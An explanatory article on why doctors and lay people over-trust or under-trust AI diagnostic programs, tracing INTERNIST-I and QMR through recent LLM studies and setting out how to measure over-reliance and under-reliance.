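# Over-trust in AI diagnostic and decision programs, and how to find each program's weak spots

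## What diagnostic programs do and why their average accuracy is not enough

A diagnostic program is software that proposes a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a finding about a patient. Some programs read X-rays and other images. Others use vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the probability that a patient will deteriorate. More recently, large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, have begun to work through whole cases. Usually a doctor or nurse decides what to do with the output. Similarly, police face recognition software proposes a match, and an officer decides whether to act on it.

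Developers tend to sum up a program's quality by its average accuracy across all the cases in a test. A hospital that relies on the program also needs to know which patients it makes mistakes on, and whether the hospital's doctors would notice. Uneven accuracy and unnoticed mistakes were both problems before the current programs existed.

### INTERNIST-I, an early expert system

An expert system is a program in which people have written down, item by item, what specialists know. In the 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-I, an expert system intended to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a physician whom other leading clinicians consulted on their hardest cases, supplied the medical knowledge, and the computer scientist Harry Pople worked on the reasoning. By the time *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal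 Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reported an evaluation of the program, it held over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings (symptoms, physical signs, test results and items of medical history).

Each disease profile listed the findings that can occur with the disease, with two numbers for each. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The "frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Every finding also had an "import", from 1 to 5, for how badly it needs explaining in any patient. The user typed in which findings the patient had and did not have, and the program scored every disease that could explain at least one finding the patient had. A finding that the disease explained added between 1 and 80 points, depending on its evoking strength. An expected finding that the patient lacked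 subtracted up to 30 points, and a finding that the disease could not explain subtracted up to 40.

For alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, recent drinking and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin each add 10 points. A fever adds only 1, because many diseases cause it. A normal appetite subtracts 15, because most people with the disease lose their appetite. One unexplained finding of medium importance subtracts another 10, which brings the total to −4.

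A total of −4 did not rule the disease out, because only the lead over rival diagnoses counted. Two diseases were rivals if one could explain every finding that the other could. The program announced the leading diagnosis if it had no rivals or led the nearest one by at least 90 points. Otherwise it asked for more findings, and when it ran out of useful questions it displayed the ranked list without choosing. After announcing a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the diagnosis could explain and started again on the rest, but it could not retract a diagnosis. The program could therefore announce a disease that fitted the patient badly if its rivals fitted worse, and it could never announce a disease missing from its knowledge.

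Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, a series of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, an invited physician, the discussant, reasons towards a diagnosis before the pathologist's findings appear. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases from 1969 and kept 19, dropping every case with a major diagnosis missing from the program. The 19 cases held 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-I correctly identified 25, including 8 that it only placed at the top of an unresolved list. By the same count, the hospital's clinicians identified 28 and the discussants 35.

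This was remarkable for a simple points scheme. But the score describes only patients whose diseases the program covered, and hospitals also see patients with other diseases. Miller and colleagues estimated that the program covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a patient with three major diagnoses, they estimated about a 42% chance that it covered all three.

INTERNIST-I could not represent how a disease develops over time. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right within hours and brings on a fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have the same pains and fever in a different order over a much longer period, but the two descriptions would differ only in one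 entry, "acute" or "chronic". The program also could not reason about anatomy. In one test case it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it concluded that a patient with pancreatitis had a liver tumour. It often missed how severe a finding was, and its most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

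Each of these limits means the program would do worse than 25 out of 43 on a certain kind of patient. A weak spot is a kind of case on which a program fails much more often than its average suggests.

### Dennett's warning and the end of the "Greek oracle"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned against overrating such programs in "Can Machines Think?" (1985), a chapter mainly about the Turing test. A machine passes this test if a questioner cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a post to an AI mailing list, summarized Dennett as concluding that the unrestricted test is strong enough if people use it well, but that weakened versions of it were everywhere. Dennett worried that people were about to make themselves dependent on the cognitive powers of computers in sensitive roles, and that overestimating those powers could do enormous harm. By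 the same reasoning, a demonstration on a few well-chosen patients is a weakened test of a diagnostic program.

Thirty years later, in *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) accepted that diagnostic systems might become better than human experts, and thought that doctors would then be morally obliged to use the systems' results. Yet he repeated that people credit such systems with too much understanding, ask more of them than their designers intended, and are tempted "to trust the results when we shouldn't". These views are compatible because a program that beats doctors on average is worth using, but its users can still go wrong if they trust it as much on other kinds of cases as on ordinary ones.

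The computer scientist Peter Denning raised a similar worry about expert systems in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (1988), where he objected to the "undue faith" people placed in programs whose behaviour in untested situations nobody could know. He imagined a diagnostic program designed before anyone understood the immune system. The program could not identify any immune disease and, unlike medical researchers, could not come to recognize the gap.

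Miller and Masarie (1990), two of INTERNIST-I's builders, argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that few physicians had adopted diagnostic expert systems because the programs were meant to do too much. In the oracle model, the physician enters a complete case and waits for the answer. This took 60 to 90 minutes with INTERNIST-I, and Miller later wrote that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult.

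Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), drew on the same disease profiles but left the physician in charge. A physician could ask which findings best confirm lupus, or propose a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained and which expected ones were absent. Four findings, among them a fever and a heart murmur, produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities headed by an infection of the heart valves. It would be hard to mistake a list of 135 for a verdict. (QMR was later one of four diagnostic systems that researchers compared on the same patients, in 1994.)

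Miller and Masarie were trying to explain why physicians ignored diagnostic programs. Programs have since become far more accurate and now produce an answer in seconds, so physicians trusting them too much has become the more pressing problem.

### How strong the programs are in 2026

Most current programs learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Developers train an image classifier on many labelled scans until it can label new ones, and they fit a risk score, such as a prediction of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), to past patients' records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 2025, 1,039 of them for radiology. Miller's team could open a disease profile and see that a finding was missing, but a trained classifier has no such list, so people find its gaps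 mainly by testing it.

LLMs have come furthest on the kind of problem that INTERNIST-I attempted. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 recent cases from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series. It listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of them and ranked it first in 52%. They also gave the related model o1 and two senior physicians the written records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department, as those records stood at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. At triage, when least is known about a patient, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the physicians at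 78.9% and 69.7%.

OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, and a current model would very likely do at least as well. But the result does not show where the model fails. At triage it missed the diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients, and the percentages do not show how many of those 25 a physician got right. Brodeur and colleagues also used a separate set of teaching cases to test "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous to overlook. On these, o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians, but with only 18 responses from the model, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Peter Brodeur also told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, doubted the model would have done as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better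 than ER doctors* (2026). The emergency cases could not confirm this informed guess.

A second result, from June 2026, concerns MIRA, an AI agent developed by a team led from Dresden. Working in a simulated hospital record system on more than 500 real emergency cases, MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and planned treatment. Nature Asia reports that its average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, against 78.1% for a panel of physicians. According to The Decoder, pancreatic cancer and pneumonia were among the conditions it diagnosed better than doctors did. Still, about one diagnosis in eight was wrong, and the average does not show whether those errors were spread over many diseases or concentrated in a few. If they were concentrated, a doctor who had seen MIRA do well on a run of other cases would have good reason to trust it, and would therefore be less likely to expect the errors.

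Some studies report much wider gaps between programs and physicians. Stanford HAI reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents, scored 85.5% on difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged about 20%. The physicians worked without their usual tools, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to practice. According to the same report, nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios instead of data from real patients. The emergency department study does not present its results as a case for replacing doctors, although others have proposed taking physicians out of some decisions altogether.

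### The terms, in one worked example

A hypothetical program checks one chest X-ray from each of 10,000 patients for collapsed lung, a condition in which air has leaked into the space around the lung. Of these patients, 200 have the condition.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the X-ray | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Program clears the X-ray | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
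| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Overall, the program classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 X-rays correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A program that cleared every X-ray would have a higher accuracy, 98%, but would miss all 200 diseased patients.

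A doctor holding a flagged X-ray needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a positive result is right. Here it is 27%, because 180 of the 670 flags are correct. It is low because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alarms than there are cases. Predictive value therefore rises as the disease becomes more common. If one in ten patients had a collapsed lung, 67% of the flags from a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

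The negative predictive value, the probability that a cleared X-ray really is clear, is 99.8%. A radiologist would have to recheck about 467 cleared X-rays, on average, to find one miss. After a few weeks of rechecking and finding nothing, it would be natural to stop looking closely. High accuracy can therefore lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it. A program that is nearly always right also gives its users very little practice in catching its errors.

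Over-reliance is narrower and means following the program's output where it is wrong and the user could have done better. A radiologist over-relies if she signs off one of the 20 X-rays the program missed when she would have seen the collapse herself. If she dismisses one of the 180 correct flags, that is under-reliance. A change of mind alone doesn't show either. Fortune describes a study from December 2025 in which 67% of the physicians who had first advised against a treatment changed their decision after an AI program suggested the opposite. That figure measures the program's influence, and the changes count as over-reliance only where the program was wrong and the physicians' first judgment was right.

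The table also doesn't show who the 20 missed patients are. They might be a random mix, or nearly all of them might have a small collapse at the top of the lung. Sensitivity would be 90% either way, but in the second case the program has a weak spot, and it would miss far more than one in ten patients at a hospital that sees many such collapses.

So anyone deciding how far to trust such a program needs to know whether its users over-rely on it, which kinds of patients it fails on, and whether a second opinion, from another program or a physician, would fail on those patients too.

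## Why users accept wrong advice from a program

Hospitals usually count on a doctor to catch a diagnostic program's mistakes, but in experiments, doctors and lay people regularly accept wrong output that they could have rejected. Carelessness is only part of the reason. Some users never see evidence that the program was wrong, and others have sensible reasons for not looking for it.

### Outcomes seldom expose the error

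In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether 105 physicians would stop trusting a bad program once they saw how their patients fared. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 who were less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

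After seeing the outcomes of all 60 patients, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, so they still believed the labels.

Their own choices had hidden the error. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Again the physicians gave it mostly to the "highly sensitive" group. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly what an average physician saw in each group of 30 patients:

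| Drug | AI's label | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

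With the effective drug, about 19 "highly sensitive" patients recovered and only 14 "less sensitive" ones, which matched the labels. But the "less sensitive" group did worse only because the physicians had given it the drug less often. A physician could have discovered this by comparing only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups, but nothing in the task prompted that comparison. Withholding the drug led to between six and seven fewer recoveries per physician in the "less sensitive" group.

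The correct rating for the useless drug was 0, but the physicians gave it 67.6 and 47.2, almost the same as the drug that worked. The totals were not misleading this time, because both groups of patients recovered equally often. However, the physicians saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and get better. To realize that the drug did nothing, they would have had to compare these patients with untreated ones, and they had left only six or seven highly sensitive patients untreated.

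Physicians who gave more doses of the useless drug also rated it more highly. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a physician who already believed in the drug would also have given more of it. Some physicians may have rated the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, instead of the drug's added benefit. That would explain why the ratings were so high, but not why they differed between the groups.

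The experiment left out nearly everything else a doctor would know about a patient. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and many probably assumed that someone had. A warning might have made them more alert. But the task was easier than real practice in one way, because the physicians learned every outcome immediately. If a program misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray and the doctor sends the patient home, another hospital may find it days later, and the first doctor may never hear of it.

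### Fluent explanations persuade people who cannot check them

Many programs now explain their output, partly so that users can spot mistakes. Whether this works seems to depend on how much the user knows.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) describes experiments in which 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without advice from an image classifier that was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its stated confidence. Some participants saw only these, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a plain-language explanation from an LLM.

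| Advice | Change in accuracy when the advice was right (percentage points) | Change when it was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. The LLM wrote reasons for whatever the classifier predicted, so wrong predictions came with reasons too. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the LLM pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, a standard warning sign. The LLM rarely invented such features, but it often cited ones that were faint or only partly present, and a lay person could not tell how much they mattered. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts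 found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

On average, the explanations still helped. With ten correct predictions for every two wrong ones, they raised lay people's accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. But they would do harm on a weak spot. If the classifier were right about only a third of moles of some unusual kind, and people reacted to its advice as they did in the experiment, the prediction alone would lower their accuracy by about 7 points and the LLM explanation by nearly 10.

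Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. For less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did, which supports this account.

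But the physicians' resistance to wrong advice is hard to judge, because without help they put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, and wrong advice could not lower that score by much. They also deferred to the LLM more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. In a separate trial, physicians did worse when researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, so medical training protects them only partially at best.

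*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. The other three each received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without an LLM. Neither of the other formats produced a clear improvement.

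Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice where an LLM has gone wrong, and the comparison with lists of five diagnoses supports this. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 63 to 80% of the time when it was first on a list, but only about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that are missing from it.

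However, radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis followed wrong ones just as rarely, 25 to 31% of the time, so adding the reasoning did not visibly help them catch errors. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases in that format and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That restriction also removed the cases where the format could matter most. The 30% figure is based on only the four cases in which GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, and could easily be different with another four.

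The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lay people in the skin experiment had nothing to compare an explanation with, and the explanation justified another program's answer. The radiologists could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan and with their own training. Even for physicians, there is little evidence that explanations expose errors. In the skin experiment, LLM explanations raised physicians' accuracy by less than the prediction alone did, though the difference may have been due to chance. An explanation, however fluent, can help expose an error only if it contains something the user can verify.

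### Experts stay close to advice they have seen

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from an answer one has already seen. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed how strongly anchoring can affect radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

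The radiologists did not also rate the mammograms without suggestions, so these drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled the very experienced radiologists, who would be unlikely to misjudge more than half of the 12 mammograms on their own.

Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Exaggerated respect for computers therefore cannot fully explain over-reliance, and wrong advice from a colleague could do similar damage.

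Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far experts move towards advice. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The weight an expert gives to advice is

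w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 29%. The weight is 9/20, or 0.45, close to the average of 0.44 that Rosbach and colleagues found. A shift of this size can matter, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist has gone from correctly rejecting the sample to wrongly accepting it. The test may then miss a mutation that should have guided the patient's treatment.

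A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better estimate than either alone. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But the experts could not reliably tell when to lower the weight. Although they gave poor advice less weight than good advice, it still shifted their estimates.

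The advice seems to have done slightly more harm than good on the decision that mattered, whether a sample passed the 25% limit. With the AI, experts changed 29 wrong decisions to right ones and 38 right decisions to wrong ones, the latter being about 7% of all 560 assessments. The AI was wrong in only some assessments, so experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the times they saw it. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice. Two estimates of the same image, made two weeks apart, would differ anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

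In each round, the experts judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The countdown did not make them abandon right decisions more often, since only half of the 38 changes happened with it. But it may have made the resulting errors larger. These estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The sample is too small to draw a firm conclusion from this difference, though the experts also gave the AI more weight overall when they were short of time. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight.

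Advice can also do harm without changing the user's mind, by repeating a mistake the user has already made. This is called false confirmation. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which the expert's first estimate and the AI's were both wrong. Experts were more confident when the two errors were similar (an average of 3.87 on a five-point scale) than when they were not (3.24). They also appeared to give the AI more weight when the errors were similar, but this result is less certain because it is hard to tell which of two nearly identical estimates the final answer follows.

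False confirmation occurs when a program agrees with a user's wrong decision. It is not quite over-reliance, since the user was already wrong, but it removes a reason to look again, order another test or ask a colleague. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong decision after an AI had agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. A doctor can take reassurance from a program's agreement only if the two tend to make mistakes on different patients.

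### Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing

People sometimes accept a wrong answer because rejecting it means more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. Others also had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, and they let more errors through. The extra work came only after a participant had rejected a figure, so it cannot have made the errors harder to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites the experiment as an example of how a preference for mental shortcuts leads to automation bias.

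A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic differences. But among the physicians who treated fictitious patients, attitudes to AI, as measured by a questionnaire, made no significant difference to how closely they followed the labels. It is therefore too early to conclude that hospitals should have sceptics check their programs.

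Results from paid online participants may not reveal much about doctors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and studies that did find the bias under similar conditions found it to be much weaker. The survey attributes this difference to online participants, many of whom have no reason to review an AI's suggestions properly. If so, the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered should have improved their participants' results. It did not, although a larger one might have. Lack of motivation also cannot easily explain the mammogram experiment, in which experts did a familiar task and still made many more errors after wrong suggestions.

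Not checking a program's advice can also be sensible. In the earlier example, a radiologist who spent two minutes rechecking each X-ray would need nearly 16 hours to find one missed collapsed lung. She could spend that time on patients whose results are in doubt.

Always deferring to a program may even be the most accurate policy. The lay people who judged moles were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with advice. If they had always copied the classifier, they would have been right 83.3% of the time. On average they relied on it too little, though they relied on it too much for the images it got wrong.

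The users who could gain the most from a program may also be the easiest to mislead. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave the wrong answer on every image that the classifier got wrong. Before seeing any advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because someone who is bad at recognizing melanoma is more likely to get those images wrong even without advice. But it also makes sense for people to rely on a program that is more accurate than they are.

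A user who is weak at the task can reasonably copy a program every time, unless the program's errors cluster in a weak spot. To catch those errors, the user needs both good judgement and knowledge of where the weak spot is.

### Some doctors give AI too little weight

Not all doctors lean towards trusting AI. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave each of 372 Danish primary care physicians six short written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each case, the physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. Half saw a result from a urine dipstick, a test strip they use routinely, and half saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

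With these figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result cuts them to a third. A physician who initially estimates a 50% chance of infection should move to 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one, whether the result came from the dipstick or the AI. In practice, physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and about 10.9 points after an AI result, or 41% less. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

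Physicians who ignored the AI tended to say they distrusted it or could not see how it reached its results. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or say that it drew on more data than they had. Nobody mentioned legal liability. Huang and colleagues point out that there are almost no malpractice suits in Denmark, so physicians in the United States might answer differently.

Distrust does not explain everything, because even the physicians who used the AI reacted too weakly to its negative results. They reacted to its positive results as strongly as the dipstick group did. A negative result is more informative than a positive one here, which doctors learn about the dipstick in training but apparently did not work out for the AI from the same two percentages. As a result, physicians were 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result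 than after a negative dipstick.

In three further cases, every physician saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told half the physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. These physicians changed their estimates as much as those who believed the two results were independent. Huang and colleagues also compared cases with the same symptoms and found that physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick as after the positive AI result alone. Doctors who are wary of an AI's result can still give too much weight to a second result that agrees with it.

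Several differences could explain why the Danish physicians were reluctant to follow the AI, while the physicians with fictitious patients followed the AI's labels. The Danish physicians made their own estimate before they saw the AI's result, and they knew that the tool was often wrong. The other physicians saw the AI's label first and had no accuracy figures. They also had no medical details to judge from, whereas the Danish cases described symptoms. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so it is unclear which matters most.

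Experience with a program may also change how much a doctor relies on it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate overall than people were. A doctor could therefore trust a program too much at first and then, after one memorable error, ignore it even when it is right.

Some doctors in a hospital might ignore a program while others follow it too readily, yet their average reliance could look reasonable. To detect both problems, the hospital would have to count separately how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

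## How to measure over-reliance in a group of users

A hospital can measure over-reliance by testing its doctors on past or written cases with known answers. Each doctor answers a case alone, sees the program's output, and then gives a final answer. Some of the outputs have to be wrong, and the doctors must not know which. The cases that reveal most about reliance are those where either the doctor's first answer or the program's output is right, but not both. They can end in four ways:

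| Doctor's first answer | Program's output | Doctor's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misled |

Two rates follow from these counts:

over-reliance rate = misled / (misled + rightly resisted)

under-reliance rate = wrongly resisted / (wrongly resisted + helped)

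Both rates would be zero for a doctor who always knew when to follow the program. Researchers often report the complements instead. "Relative self-reliance" is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and "relative AI reliance" is 100% minus the under-reliance rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found relative AI reliance in ten of them. They also warn against using trust questionnaires instead, since people can express high trust in a program simply because it agrees with them.

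### Counting the outcomes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, followed this procedure with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based assistant that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Chanda and colleagues report the main counts, and the rest follow from their totals:

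| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 110 (helped) | 61 (wrongly resisted) |
| Right | Wrong | 31 (rightly resisted) | 17 (misled) |
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

The over-reliance rate was 17 out of 48, or 35%, and the under-reliance rate was 61 out of 171, or 36%, but the physicians' accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of that gain might have come from thinking about the questions a second time. But the physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong first answers when CORA was also wrong, so a second look probably contributed little.

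Other definitions would give very different figures for the same physicians. In about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that definition, the rate for Chanda's physicians would be 61 out of 92, or 66%, although in 44 of those cases the physician had been wrong from the start. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), the "misleading rate" is the share of all initially correct diagnoses that became wrong, including those the program agreed with. Their rate would then be 23 out of 521, or 4%. A reader comparing two studies should therefore check the denominator of each rate.

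The "switch fraction", used in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and many other experiments, is the share of disagreements in which users adopt the program's answer. It is easy to calculate, but a change of mind alone does not show over-reliance.

Splitting the counts by what the user saw also helps. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, CORA misled the physician in 15 of 23 cases where at least one passage seemed supportive, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. A passage could be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they already believed the answer.

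Some programs make suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, so there is no independent first diagnosis to record. A comparison group without the suggestions can then show how often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but in some, chosen at random, the physician could not see its suggestions.

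When the assistant was wrong, the physician's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Most of the matches were therefore mistakes that physicians also made without help. The difference of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of the assistant's influence, but with so few physicians it could be due to chance. (The assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.)

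### Planting errors in the advice

A good program makes so few mistakes that over-reliance on it is hard to measure precisely. Chanda's 736 decisions included only 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong, about one per physician. That is far too few to compare individual physicians, and even for the whole group, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%. Estimating this rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 5,400 decisions, or about 1,000 if half of CORA's answers were wrong. Researchers therefore often plant errors in the advice.

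Qazi and colleagues (2026) did this in a trial published in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written patient cases) and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. According to the trial's registration, copied in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

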